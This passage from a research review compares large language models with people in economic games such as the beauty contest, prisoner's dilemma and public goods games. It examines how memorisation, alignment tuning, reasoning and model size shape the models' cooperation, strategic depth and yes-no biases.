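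The difference matters against an opponent who cycles from rock to paper to scissors. Each move makes up a third of the total, so the counts in the human program can't help predict the next one. The Gemini table would soon predict every move. People can still learn to exploit the cycle by tracking which of their own moves have won, but that takes longer.

All of the fitted programs are level-1 players, which predict the opponent without considering that the opponent may be predicting them. Both people and models won less often against opponent programs that predicted their moves. The models' advantage in this experiment therefore came from a more detailed record of the opponent, not from more steps of reasoning about what the opponent expects them to do.

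In this game, Google's and OpenAI's leading models were more alike than OpenAI's own closed and open-weight models. A program fitted to Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro or GPT-5.1 could predict the other two models' moves almost as well as those of the model it was fitted to. GPT OSS 120B, OpenAI's open-weight model, did not fit this pattern.

### Beliefs about what the opponent believes

Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, looked for those further steps directly. They compared 251 people with 2,099 separate sessions of models from four families, three closed (GPT-5, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash) and one open-weight (DeepSeek).

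In their inspection game, the player was an employee who chose in each of 150 rounds whether to work or shirk, while an employer chose whether to inspect. Shirking was the better choice if the employer didn't inspect. The employer was a program designed to predict how the employee would react to its choices, so the player had to keep adapting. In one condition, the researchers asked the model to predict the employer's choice, then used the prediction to select the best reply.

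| | Points per round | Rounds worked | Rounds with a change of choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | about 27 | 34% | 46% |
| GPT-5 | 26.6 | 34% | 53% |
| GPT-4.1 | 18.5 | 5% | 4% |
| GPT-4.1 with prediction | 27.8 | 47% | 70% |
| DeepSeek | 18.0 | 1% | 0.4% |
| DeepSeek with prediction | 25.1 | 40% | 39% |

GPT-5 earned about as much as people did and worked about as often. GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek shirked almost every time, which an adaptive employer can easily punish. Asking the models for a prediction raised the earnings of GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek, and raised Gemini 2.0 Flash's earnings from 14.2 to 22.4.

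Sohail and colleagues attribute the gains to better reasoning about the opponent. Their accuracy data support this only for GPT-4.1, which predicted the employer's choice more often than chance. DeepSeek did no better than chance and Gemini did worse, yet both earned much more than before. These two models probably gained because they stopped making the same choice every round.

The researchers also fitted several learning rules to the choices. In the rule that fitted people best, the player considers how their own choices influence the employer. This rule also fitted GPT-5 best when it was not asked for a prediction, although the rule underestimated how often GPT-5 changed its choice. DeepSeek with the standard prompt was closest to a simple rule that repeats choices that have been rewarded.

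In a second experiment, GPT-5, DeepSeek and 184 of the people played 40 rounds of rock-paper-scissors against programs set to level 0, 1 or 2. GPT-5 scored higher than people at every level. As the opponent's level rose, GPT-5's scores improved, people's fell slightly and DeepSeek's fell sharply. The fitted beliefs showed a similar pattern, with GPT-5 adjusting to all three opponents and people clearly adjusting only to the simplest.

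The conditions favoured the model, however. People had three seconds for each choice, while GPT-5, a reasoning model, could work through the problem first. Each person also faced the three opponents in succession, whereas models faced only one per session. GPT-5 reasoned more deeply than people under time pressure, but it may not do so when people have longer to think. Players who more often judged the opponent's level correctly did not score significantly higher, so the link between accurate beliefs and success is also uncertain.

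### One level for the whole game

Not every model adapts like this. Teo argues that models are "static" level-k players, meaning that they pick a level of reasoning suited to the type of game and keep it. Teo tested open-weight Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters in 360 combinations of size, temperature and other settings.

In the beauty contest, each model's guesses clustered at one or two numbers, while people's guesses were spread over several levels of reasoning. Combining models with different sizes and settings raised the relative spread from 0.11 for a single set-up to 0.18, close to the human 0.20. A researcher can therefore build a varied population from models that each vary little, but this does not show that the models choose their answers for the same reasons people do.

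Teo also reports that guesses fell as models grew, which suggests more steps of reasoning, but this trend excludes two of the six sizes. The 3-billion model averaged about 39 in its ordinary form and about 1 after heavy compression to save memory. The 32-billion model answered 44.44 at every temperature. By the usual formula, that is level 0.29, or hardly any reasoning. But 44.44 is also 100 × (2/3)², the answer of someone who starts from the highest possible number and takes two steps, so the level researchers assign to a model depends on where they assume it started.

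The evidence from the public goods game is stronger. The 32-billion-parameter model contributed 1.8 to 3.3 tokens more when the game had no fixed end than when it had a known number of rounds, as a strategic player might. But when Teo told it that the current round was the last, it contributed its usual amount at all but one temperature. It seems to have responded to the kind of game without reasoning about what the last round meant. When Teo stated the other players' average contribution, the model raised its own contribution by about half a token or more for every extra token from the others, which is close to what many people do.

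Some larger models do not fit this description. Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-4.1 stopped cooperating in the last round of Affonso's games, and GPT-5 adjusted to its opponents in Sohail and colleagues' experiments. Teo accepts that backward induction may appear in models larger than those tested.

### Could memory explain the results?

One explanation for the mixed record is that models have memorised famous games. Gao and colleagues asked each model 100 times to recite the instructions for the beauty contest and for the 11-20 game. The models recited the beauty contest instructions correctly 75 to 100% of the time. For the 11-20 game, only Claude 3 Sonnet succeeded, about 3% of the time. This fits the results showing deep reasoning in the famous beauty contest and shallow reasoning in the obscure 11-20 game. But the two sets of results come from different models, tested more than a year apart.

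In a separate, theoretical paper, Teo develops the idea into a general account of why people and models differ. People have limited memory, attention and time, so their choices depart from the strategic answer in systematic ways. Teo writes a human choice as the strategic answer plus a correction, δ. A model that has read a game's worked solution can retrieve it without facing those limits, so its δ should be close to zero in well-known games. In an unfamiliar game, the model has to compute an answer and will make errors, but these should follow patterns in its training data and differ from human errors.

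*Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (Zhang and Sarkar, 2026) cites two studies that offer some support. In one, models did much worse on games with randomly generated payoffs than on famous games. In the other, models kept giving the well-known answer to a game after new payoffs had moved the equilibrium.

Many results for famous games fit this account poorly, however. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated in more than half of last rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, one of the best-known games. Most of the 2024 flagships offered half in the ultimatum game instead of the smallest amount. In the beauty contest, only Llama 4 Maverick regularly guessed near 0. Teo allows the strategic answer to be a level-k answer instead of the Nash equilibrium where equilibrium is an implausible guide to behaviour. This fits more of the evidence but makes the account harder to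 prove wrong. Training data include both textbook solutions and the results of human experiments, and the account does not explain why a model would retrieve one and not the other.

Models can also reason several steps ahead in games they are unlikely to have seen. Zhang and Sarkar invented a version of the 11-20 game for five players in a ring. A player gets a bonus of 10 for asking for exactly 3 less than the neighbour on the left, and a bonus of 3 for asking for exactly 7 more than the neighbour on the right. For levels 0 to 9, the best requests are 20, 17, 14, 11, 18, 15, 12, 19, 16 and 13. A model cannot find all of these by always subtracting 3, because that rule fails at level 4.

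Zhang and Sarkar tested the closed Claude Sonnet 4.6 and three open-weight models, DeepSeek v4 Pro, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 3.6 27B, on this and three other altered games. When the prompt described the opponents' level, the models generally took the right number of reasoning steps, even against opponents who reasoned far more deeply than people usually do. When the models had to infer the level from 30 past moves, their accuracy fell sharply, by an amount that varied between games. The models could evidently compute answers they could not have looked up, but they had difficulty judging how deeply someone else reasons, which a player also needs to do to play well against people. Zhang and Sarkar tested no people, and a model that can take nine steps when told to may still take only one by default.

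Memory may explain part of the gap between models and people, but it doesn't easily explain why models differ from one another. The textbook argument for guessing 0 in the beauty contest is probably in every company's training data. All five models in the study by Alekseenko and colleagues knew it in some form, since each followed the reasoning to 0 in at least some of its explanations. But they differed in how often they used it. Llama 4 Maverick did so in 61% of its answers, Gemini 2.5 Flash in 29%, GPT-4o in 7%, and Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o mini in 2% or less. Training data might still explain these differences if some companies' data contain many more worked solutions. Later training might also explain them, as might the amount of computation a model spends on an answer, which Teo suggests is the relevant limit for reasoning models.

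Alekseenko and colleagues also rewrote the beauty contest, first with synonyms and then as a television show in which contestants put stones into a pot. If the models differed mainly in how well they remembered the standard wording, disguising the game should have made their choices more similar.

| Average guess against undergraduates | Original | Synonyms | Television show |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 22.2 | 33.5 | 29.0 |
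| GPT-4o | 22.0 | 18.7 | 22.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 16.2 | 17.0 | 17.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 14.9 | 7.5 | 13.6 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 2.8 | 6.6 | 0.0 |

The gap between the highest and lowest averages grew instead, from 19 points to 27 with synonyms and 29 with the television show. Claude Sonnet 4's average hardly changed, while synonyms alone took GPT-4o mini from about level 2 to level 1, close to the human average of 36.7. Both versions kept the range of 0 to 100 and the fraction of the average, so a model could still have recognised the game. But memory of the usual wording clearly doesn't explain the differences between these five models.

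## Does alignment tuning make models less like people?

Affonso attributes the differences in cooperation between companies' models to alignment tuning, and Gu attributes the moderate offers of consumer assistants to it too. Neither compared the same model before and after tuning. Researchers have made that comparison only with open-weight models, because developers of closed models keep their base models private.

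Studies find that the effect of alignment tuning depends on the task. Tuning usually makes a model worse at predicting people who interact repeatedly, but often better at predicting people who make a single decision. When small open-weight models play against copies of themselves, tuning tends to make them less cooperative, although people commonly assume it makes them more so.

### Predicting people who play repeatedly

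Shapira and colleagues compared 120 pairs of open-weight models from 23 families. Each pair consists of a base model and a tuned model from the same developer. They tested both models on 10,050 decisions by real people in four groups of games. In each group, they counted a win for the model whose probabilities correlated more strongly with the human decisions.

| Game | What the person decides | Human decisions | Wins for base models | Wins for tuned models |
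|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bargaining | Whether to accept a division of money that loses value each round | 1,788 | 75 | 4 |
| Persuasion | Whether to buy on a seller's word, over 20 rounds | 3,180 | 32 | 4 |
| Negotiation | Whether to accept a price, refuse it or trade elsewhere | 1,182 | 25 | 1 |
| Prisoner's dilemma and battle of the sexes | Which of two actions to take, over 10 rounds | 3,900 | 81 | 13 |
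| Total | | 10,050 | 213 | 22 |

(In the battle of the sexes, both players gain by choosing the same option, but each prefers a different one.)

Each prompt described the game up to the person's decision and ended with an unfinished line for the model to complete with a decision word. If the model gave "accept" a probability of 60% and "reject" 20%, the predicted chance of acceptance was 60/(60 + 20), or 75%. The standard prompt put the model in the person's position without asking it to forecast human behaviour. The test is therefore closer to playing the game than the word "prediction" suggests, although the record always contained the person's earlier moves, not the model's.

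Shapira and colleagues dropped a pair from a group of games if either version gave the decision words less than 80% of the probability, or if both versions had correlations with people below 0.3. This left 235 of 480 possible comparisons. Base models also won under every other threshold they tried. The 235 comparisons are not independent, because 97 of them involve versions of Alibaba's Qwen. However, base models won the majority in each of the seven largest families.

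The size of the advantage varied by game and was greater among larger models. In bargaining, the median gap in correlation was 0.22 for models with fewer than 3 billion parameters and 0.36 for those with at least 14 billion. In negotiation, it rose from 0.35 to 0.43. In the prisoner's dilemma and the battle of the sexes, it was only 0.04 for the small models and 0.11 for the large ones. These two games most resemble those in which researchers have compared commercial models, so tuning may have a much smaller effect in those comparisons than one would expect from 213 wins to 22.

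The format of the prompt may explain part of the base models' advantage, but not most of it. Base models originally received plain text, while tuned models received the same material in their usual chat format, with markers separating the system's text from the user's. Under those conditions, base models won 9.7 comparisons for each one they lost. When Shapira and colleagues gave both versions plain text, the ratio was 5 to 1. When both received the chat format, which the base models had never been trained on, it was 5.3 to 1.

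Changing the prompts' wording made even less difference. Across ten versions of the bargaining and negotiation prompts, base models won 959 of 1,003 comparisons. Some versions included an explicit question about what a human would do, and others described the player as selfish, emotional or concerned with fairness. Base models did need the unfinished line at the end of the prompt. Without it, the probability they gave to the decision words fell from about 90% to below 10%, which helps explain why most researchers use tuned models despite these results.

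### Predicting a single decision

The advantage reversed when people made only one decision. Shapira and colleagues tested 71 of the pairs on about 93,000 human decisions from 2,416 computer-generated games that people had played once. Tuned models won 57 comparisons and base models won 14. Tuned models won most comparisons in each of the twelve types of game, including the prisoner's dilemma. They also won 62 to 28 on 1,001 choices between two lotteries, which involve no other player.

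The same reversal appeared within the repeated games when the researchers separated the first round from the rest.

| Game | First round: base wins / tuned wins | Later rounds: base wins / tuned wins |
|---|---|---|
| Bargaining | 32 / 61 | 82 / 4 |
| Negotiation | 33 / 39 | 56 / 1 |
| Persuasion | 23 / 30 | 31 / 8 |

Among the first-round results, only the one for bargaining is clearly more than chance. Tossing a coin for each comparison would quite often produce scores as uneven as 39 to 33 or 30 to 23. But the swing towards base models from the second round onwards is large in all three games.

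Shapira and colleagues attribute the pattern to a normative bias. Raters reward answers that are cooperative, fair and socially appropriate, so tuning trains a model to reproduce how people are supposed to behave. This is useful where people behave roughly as they should, but misleading where they bluff, retaliate or adjust to a particular partner. If tuning had just removed some of the base model's information about human behaviour, tuned models should also have done worse than base models on single decisions.

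The researchers compared human choices and model predictions in the one-shot games with the Nash equilibrium. Human choices correlated with the equilibrium at 0.62. The predictions of tuned models correlated with it at 0.41 on average, and those of base models at 0.28. Tuning therefore moved the predictions closer to the equilibrium, which people in these games roughly follow.

The weakness in this argument is that "normative" covers two standards that can conflict. In a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, defection is the equilibrium for selfish players, while a rater who likes fair and cooperative answers would presumably prefer cooperation. A shift towards the equilibrium is therefore not evidence that raters' taste for fairness caused it. Developers also tune models on correct solutions to problems, which could produce the same shift.

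A simpler explanation for base models' advantage after the first round is that the prompt then usually contains the same person's earlier decisions, which reveal their habits. A base model is trained only to continue text in keeping with what came before, so it may be better at picking up a pattern such as a player rejecting every offer below half. A tuned model may rely more on what a reasonable player would do. Shapira and colleagues leave open which feature of repeated play gives base models their advantage.

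A much larger comparison gives this second explanation some support. In *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) collected transcripts of psychology experiments with 208,021 participants and almost 26 million responses. They measured how much probability the open-weight Qwen 3, Llama 3 and Olmo 3 models assigned to what each person did. The base model beat its tuned version in almost every comparison, and tuned models did worse on average in every kind of experiment. Many of the tasks, such as judging whether "seaplane" is an English word, involve no other player, so reputation and retaliation can't explain the result there. However, each transcript covers a person's whole session, including their earlier answers.

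The two studies also measure success differently, which could account for some of the disagreement about non-strategic choices. Binz and colleagues' measure penalizes confident wrong predictions, while a correlation doesn't. Tuning tends to make models more certain, so a tuned model could score worse on this measure even if its most probable answer were still the one people gave. Binz and colleagues checked for this and found that accuracy also fell, which greater certainty alone would not have caused.

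The average effect is small, at 0.11 standard deviations for models tuned to follow instructions, but it has grown in newer models. The gap between base and tuned models rose from 0.02 in Qwen 2 to 0.04, 0.13 and then 0.16 in successive generations up to Qwen 3.5. The base models became better at predicting people over the same period, so the widening gap does not come from worse pretraining.

Whether further training makes a model less human depends on the behaviour that the training rewards. Binz and colleagues found that training Centaur, an open-weight version of Llama, on psychology experiments made it 0.28 standard deviations better at predicting people's behaviour on tasks outside its training set.

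### How a reward changes the probability of cooperating

A standard formula for preference training shows how rewards could produce large differences between models. A developer that uses RLHF usually limits how far the model can drift in pursuit of higher scores. The training aims to maximise

average reward − β × KL divergence from the starting model

The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another, and is 0 when they are identical. The developer chooses β, the price of drifting. The best solution to this problem is

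tuned probability ∝ starting probability × exp(reward / β)

where ∝ means "proportional to", because the tuned probabilities must still add up to 1. For a choice between cooperating and defecting, it is easier to work with odds, the probability of cooperating divided by the probability of defecting:

tuned odds = starting odds × exp(scaled reward advantage)

The scaled reward advantage is the reward for cooperating minus the reward for defecting, divided by β.

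A starting model that cooperates 45% of the time, about as often as MobLab players did in the first round, has odds of cooperating of 0.45/0.55, or about 0.82. A scaled advantage of +2 for cooperating multiplies those odds by e² (about 7.39), which raises them to about 6.05 and the cooperation rate to 86%. An advantage of −2 lowers the odds to 0.11 and the rate to 10%.

Two companies could therefore start with base models that behave identically and sell models whose cooperation rates differ by 76 percentage points. Their models could differ even if both companies used the same rewards, because halving β doubles the advantage from +2 to +4 and raises cooperation to 98%.

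These numbers illustrate the formula and do not measure any company's training. Nobody outside the companies knows their rewards or their values of β, and real training may stop well short of the best solution. The formula also applies to each prompt separately. If a developer never trains on economic games, a model's behaviour in them depends on what carries over from rewards for ordinary conversation, which the formula cannot predict.

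The formula can also explain why tuned models vary less than people. If a starting model retaliates 5% of the time and every alternative has a scaled advantage of 2 over retaliation, the rate falls to 0.7%. Shapira and colleagues argue that this is how tuning removes bluffing and retaliation, which raters would not endorse but people often use in repeated games.

In *Are Human-Aligned Models Models of Humans?*, Yuan, Lin and colleagues (2026) use the same formula to work out when a tuned model would match human behaviour. If the starting model already matches people, any difference in reward moves it away from them, towards the option with the higher reward. If it does not, tuning can correct it, but only with exactly the right reward. For example, if people cooperate 37% of the time and the model 45%, the scaled advantage has to be −0.33. If the value is closer to zero, the model remains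 too cooperative, and if it is more than about twice that size, the model ends up further from people than it started. Raters choose the more helpful of two answers, so there is no reason to expect their choices to produce the right value.

Yuan and colleagues tested the argument on written answers rather than games. They took questions from online forums where people had both written the answers and voted on them, and trained open-weight Qwen and Llama models on them. For some models, they weighted every answer to a question equally. For others, they gave more weight to the popular answers or to the unpopular ones. As the weights became more unequal, the models fitted unseen human answers less well, regardless of which answers the weights favoured. Shuffling the weights at random worsened the fit at least as much.

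Developers often tune their models on text written by other models, which could by itself make the tuned models less human. Most comparisons of base and tuned models mix this effect with that of the tuning method. In this experiment, people wrote every answer and cast every vote, and the models still moved away from human behaviour. Direct preference optimisation, a common method that trains on pairs of preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model, had a similar effect when the starting model had first been trained to match the human answers.

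### Does tuning make models nicer?

Researchers have often credited RLHF with making models kind. Araujo and Uhlig suggested that it had made some models too polite in the ultimatum game. *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (Lekeas and Stamatopoulos, 2026) cites an earlier study that attributed GPT-4's cooperation to RLHF. If this were generally true, a model should become more cooperative with each stage of tuning.

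*COOPSHIFT* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested this with seven lines of open-weight models, with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters each. It compared three stages of each line: the base model, the model after supervised fine-tuning (SFT), and a later version that its developer optimised on preferences or rewards. Copies of each version played seven games with one another for 200 rounds. The prompt gave the chance of another round as 99% and included the results of either the last two rounds or the last 40.

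Models cooperated less when shown a longer record of past play, and tuning strengthened this effect. Across the six two-option games, the longer record reduced cooperation by an average of 1.2 percentage points in base models, 8.1 after SFT and 10.9 after further optimisation. It reduced cooperation in both tuned versions of all seven model lines, but increased it in five of the seven base models.

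Overall cooperation also fell. The table shows average cooperation rates when 40 rounds were visible, calculated from the published rates at four levels of cost or benefit.

| Game | Base | After SFT | After further optimisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods game | 58% | 38% | 37% |
| Shared resource (take less or more) | 65% | 31% | 23% |
| Three-player prisoner's dilemma | 54% | 14% | 10% |
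| Volunteer's dilemma (one volunteer is enough) | 76% | 47% | 40% |
| Joint project (pays only if enough players join) | 87% | 76% | 78% |

Most of the change came with SFT. The decline caused by a longer record grew by 6.9 points between the base models and the SFT models. It grew by another 2.8 points with further optimisation, but that increase is too small and varied to distinguish from zero. The reward formula describes the later step, so it can't explain most of the change. Example answers seem to have changed these models more than rewards did.

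Liu and colleagues suggest that a feedback loop may be responsible. A model that withdraws cooperation after its partner defects gives the partner a reason to do the same, and cooperation keeps declining if neither readily resumes it. Playing against a copy of itself would make this worse, since both sides share the tendency. A tuned model might cooperate much more with a forgiving partner.

Researchers who tested models only on isolated choices could miss this decline and conclude that the later stage of training had made the models kinder. When asked for one contribution to a public good, with no history, the fully tuned models cooperated 8.6 points more often than the SFT models on average. In repeated play with a long record, they cooperated 0.8 points less. The change was clearest in the volunteer's dilemma, where they went from cooperating 2.7 points more than the SFT models to 7.3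 points less, and the difference moved in this direction in all seven lines.

The models do not seem to have become purely selfish either. Liu and colleagues told tuned models that the current round of a public goods game was the last, then either showed or hid the record of earlier play. A selfish player would contribute nothing in both cases. Seeing the record lowered contributions by about 16 points after SFT and 12 points after further optimisation, although the second figure varied widely between lines. The models still reacted to earlier play, as people often do, even though no future earnings were at stake.

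The names of the moves can also affect how models play. In Lekeas and Stamatopoulos's experiments, three large tuned models, Llama 3 70B and two versions of Qwen 2.5, cooperated in every round of a 50-round prisoner's dilemma when they had to answer without reasoning first, even though the prompt named mutual defection as the equilibrium. The pattern disappeared when neutral labels replaced the words "Cooperate" and "Defect". This looks more like a preference for an approved word than concern for the other player, though the experiment does not show whether pretraining or tuning produced it.

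### Less cooperative does not mean less human

Liu and colleagues had no human participants, so their results show that tuning changed the models but not whether it made them less like people. Tuning may have moved the models closer to people in the public goods game, where the tuned models' rates almost exactly match the human average of 37.7% and the base models' 58% is far above it. In the three-player prisoner's dilemma, the base models' 54% looks more human because it is close to the 56.1% for people with a fixed partner, although the human figure comes from a two-player game with different payoffs.

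Base models may cooperate about half the time partly because they barely understand the game and choose almost at random. Their average cooperation rate in the three-player dilemma was 54.3% both when cooperating helped the others most and when it helped them least, which is consistent with near-random choice. That can't be the whole explanation, because base models joined the joint project 87% of the time, and some reacted clearly to past play.

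The tuned models responded more strongly to the cost of contributing to the public good. As that cost rose, cooperation fell from 59.8% to 57.2% in base models and from 42.2% to 31.4% in fully tuned ones. Mengel found that people also cooperate less when cooperating is riskier, so in this respect tuning may make a model more humanlike even as it lowers the cooperation rate. Liu and colleagues also cite an experiment in which people cooperated most when they could see a moderate amount of history, so some loss of cooperation with a longer record is not a sign that a model behaves unlike people.

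Companies also tune their models differently. The seven lines used different example answers and different rewards, and one had specialised in mathematics. Liu and colleagues followed another of the lines, Nvidia's Nemotron-Cascade, through seven stages. Instruction-following training, which came after RLHF, raised its cooperation in both single decisions and repeated play, but its cooperation still declined more with a longer record than the base model's did. If one later stage can raise cooperation again, two companies that both use RLHF could easily release models with very different cooperation rates.

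### Moral choices and the word "no"

Tuning can also create biases that look like moral preferences. In the first of four studies in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) gave 22 realistic dilemmas to 285 Americans and four models. Three of the models were closed (GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5) and one was open-weight (Llama 3.1). In the nine dilemmas that set a person's own interest against the good of a group, the models chose the altruistic option more often than people did.

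Much of this apparent altruism may have been a preference for doing nothing. In one example, a person hates a job that helps many others, so staying is the altruistic choice and also requires no action. According to 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No*, people chose the altruistic option about half the time, whether or not it required them to act. The models also chose it about half the time when it required action, but 99.25% of the time when it didn't.

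Omission bias, the preference for doing nothing over acting, also appeared in dilemmas about breaking a moral rule for a greater benefit. People have this bias too, but it was stronger in the models. Most of the models also leaned towards answering "no", so their advice could change when the question was reworded. A model might answer "no" when asked whether to help a roommate, and "no" again when asked whether to stay in a meeting instead. In everyday dilemmas adapted from Reddit, rewording the question this way changed people's answers by 4.6 percentage points and the four models' answers by 9.8 to 33.7 points.

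In their last study, Cheung and colleagues looked for the cause by comparing the base version of Llama 3.1 with its chatbot version and with Centaur (Dolan, 2025, *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*). Only the chatbot version had strong omission and yes-no biases. This is good evidence that tuning produced them in Llama 3.1, and it fits Binz and colleagues' finding that training on human choices has a different effect from training an assistant. However, the comparison covers only one open-weight family. Cheung and colleagues could observe the biases in the three closed models, but had no base versions to show whether tuning caused them.

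*Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026), a follow-up on ten newer closed models, shows that the biases differ between models. A "no" can reflect a judgment, a bias towards the word itself or a preference for whichever option comes last. Huang varied these separately over 1.35 million trials and scored each effect from −1 to 1. Claude Sonnet 4.5, with its reasoning turned off, leaned most towards "no" overall, at −0.91. The word accounted for −0.70 of this and its position for −0.21, with no clear sign of a preference for rejecting things.

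GPT-5.6 Luna, also run without reasoning, had the reverse problem. Its overall lean was only −0.08, so it would have passed a test that only flipped the question. But when letters replaced "yes" and "no", it favoured whichever letter stood for approval, with a pull of 0.42. Both models come from companies that tune their assistants extensively, but their results went in opposite directions. Without the base versions, it is impossible to tell from Huang's data how much of either pull comes from tuning.

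Such habits can distort results in economic games. Affonso's neutral letters and shuffled options protect against a bias towards a word or position, but not against a bias towards approval. Many experiments ask more directly whether a model accepts an offer. A model biased towards the word "no" would reject more ultimatum offers when asked "Do you accept?" than when asked "Do you refuse?" A researcher who used only the first question could mistake that habit for a humanlike dislike of unfair offers.

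## Do reasoning training and model size explain the differences?

Reasoning at length before answering makes some models cooperate less and guess lower in the beauty contest, but it doesn't explain why models from different companies behave so differently. In one prisoner's dilemma, reasoning models from four companies cooperated at rates ranging from 0% to 96%. The effect of size and generation depends on the task. Larger and newer models answer probability questions more accurately, while their choices between risky options tend to look more like people's.

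### Four changes that often come together

OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024 and o1 that December. These closed models belong to different generations, and only o1 went through reasoning training. o1 also reasons every time it answers, which GPT-4o normally doesn't. Their sizes may differ too, but OpenAI hasn't published them. If o1 cooperates less than GPT-4o, any of these four differences could be the cause.

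Some comparisons separate the four better than others.

| Comparison | What changes |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o answering directly or after writing out reasoning steps | Reasoning at the time of the answer, and the answer format |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking off or on | Reasoning at the time of the answer |
| OpenAI's o3-mini at low, medium or high effort | Amount of reasoning at the time of the answer |
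| Llama 3 8B and 70B (open-weight) | Mainly size |
| DeepSeek V3 and R1 (open-weight) | Reasoning training, reasoning at the time of the answer, and other tuning |
| GPT-4o and o1, or Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking | Generation, reasoning training, reasoning at the time of the answer, and possibly size |

None of these comparisons isolates the effect of reasoning training. A researcher would need two versions of a model that differ only in that training, and would have to stop both from reasoning before they answer. V3 and R1 come closest, because DeepSeek trained both from the same base model, but R1 always reasons first.

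### Switching reasoning on

*Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) had GPT-4o play one round of a four-player public goods game. Each player either contributed 100 points or kept them. GPT-4o contributed 96% of the time when it answered directly and 33% of the time when it first wrote out 15 reasoning steps. Most of the drop appeared with only five or six steps. The model's parameters were the same throughout, so training can't account for the change.

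The content of those steps may matter as much as their number. GPT-4o divided the decision into steps itself, and in one example the last step included ensuring its own self-interest, although the instructions had not told it to be selfish. Analysing the game may lead the model to treat it as an exercise in maximising its own points.

Li and Shirado also asked GPT-4o to reflect on its first answer and respond again, which reduced cooperation by 57.7%. This is weaker evidence because asking again may suggest that the first answer was wrong. Also, almost every first answer was to cooperate, so almost any changed answer would lower the rate.

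In other models, switching reasoning on made much less difference. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's contributions to the public good fell only from 99% to 93% with extended thinking. In Affonso's repeated games, thinking lowered the cooperation rate by 0.5 percentage points for Claude Haiku 4.5 and by 2 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Unlike GPT-4o, all three had reasoning training, which might also have changed the answers they give with thinking off. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet cooperated almost every time with thinking off, so the training can't have done much to reduce cooperation in this model.

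### Four companies' standard and reasoning models

Li and Shirado then compared a standard and a reasoning version from each of four companies, with 100 trials per game.

| Model | Dictator game: average share given | Prisoner's dilemma: cooperation | Public goods game: cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 50% | 95% | 96% |
| o1 | 42% | 16% | 20% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 47% | 96% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 30% | 3% | 2% |
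| DeepSeek V3 (open-weight) | 49% | 3% | 23% |
| DeepSeek R1 (open-weight) | 28% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 41% | 100% | 99% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking | 32% | 96% | 93% |

The reasoning version was less generous in every game, but the gap between companies hardly narrowed. In the prisoner's dilemma, cooperation ranged from 3% to 100% among the standard versions and from 0% to 96% among the reasoning versions. Reasoning therefore can't be the main reason Claude cooperated and DeepSeek's models didn't.

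Less cooperation often brought the models closer to people. In this prisoner's dilemma, a player could keep 100 points or give them to a partner, who received 200. Mengel's measures of risk and temptation both equal 1 in this game, which is the median for the experiments that produced the human average cooperation rate of 37%. GPT-4o was 58 percentage points above that average, while o1 was 21 percentage points below it. Gemini's reasoning version was also closer to people than its standard version, and only DeepSeek's was further away. In the dictator game, where people usually give 20 to 30%, all four reasoning versions were closer to the human average than their standard versions.

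The study's title comes from a 2012 experiment in which people who decided faster contributed more to a public good. Researchers still dispute whether this means people are intuitively generous and become selfish on reflection. To explain the similar pattern in models, Li and Shirado suggest that human feedback trains cooperation into a model's quick answers, while reasoning methods carry over a win-or-lose approach from poker-playing programs. They didn't test either idea. DeepSeek V3 doesn't fit the first one well, because it is a tuned model and answered directly, but cooperated only 3% of the time.

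Reasoning training affected punishment less consistently. When one player had taken points from another, GPT-4o paid to punish the taker in 98% of trials and o1 in 59%. But DeepSeek R1 punished in every trial, compared with 95% for V3. R1 also refused ultimatum offers below 22% on average, whereas V3 accepted anything above 10%. R1's threshold is closer to that of people, who often reject offers below 20 to 30%.

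Over ten rounds of the public goods game, groups of four GPT-4o players earned an average of 3,932 points and groups of four o1 players earned 740. In mixed groups, o1 earned more than GPT-4o by contributing less. But o1 contributed more with GPT-4o partners than without them, so it doesn't follow a fixed rule of defecting.

### Repeating a human experiment

*Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (Zheng, Zhou and Wang, 2025) provides a closer comparison with people. It uses six models to repeat a 2005 experiment by the economist Pedro Dal Bó. Two players each earned 65 if both cooperated and 35 if both defected. If only one defected, that player earned 100 and the other earned 10. Some players knew how many rounds there would be, while others knew only the chance of another round.

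| Cooperation rate (%) | 1 round | 2 rounds | 4 rounds | 0% chance of another | 50% chance | 75% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 10.3 | 10.1 | 21.4 | 9.2 | 27.4 | 37.6 |
| GPT-4o | 21.9 | 37.5 | 46.9 | 31.2 | 48.4 | 36.6 |
| o1 | 0.0 | 3.1 | 3.1 | 3.1 | 9.0 | 4.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 37.5 | 25.0 | 30.5 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 98.7 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking | 25.0 | 37.5 | 40.6 | 62.5 | 65.2 | 65.9 |
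| DeepSeek V3 | 12.5 | 25.0 | 21.1 | 3.1 | 22.7 | 13.5 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.6 | 0.0 | 1.6 | 0.8 |

The reasoning model matches people more closely than the company's other model at OpenAI and Anthropic, but less closely at DeepSeek. Averaged over the six conditions, the gap between the model and people is 16 percentage points for o1 and 18 for GPT-4o. It is 30 points for the Claude reasoning model and 46 for the other Claude model, but 19 for DeepSeek R1 and 9 for V3.

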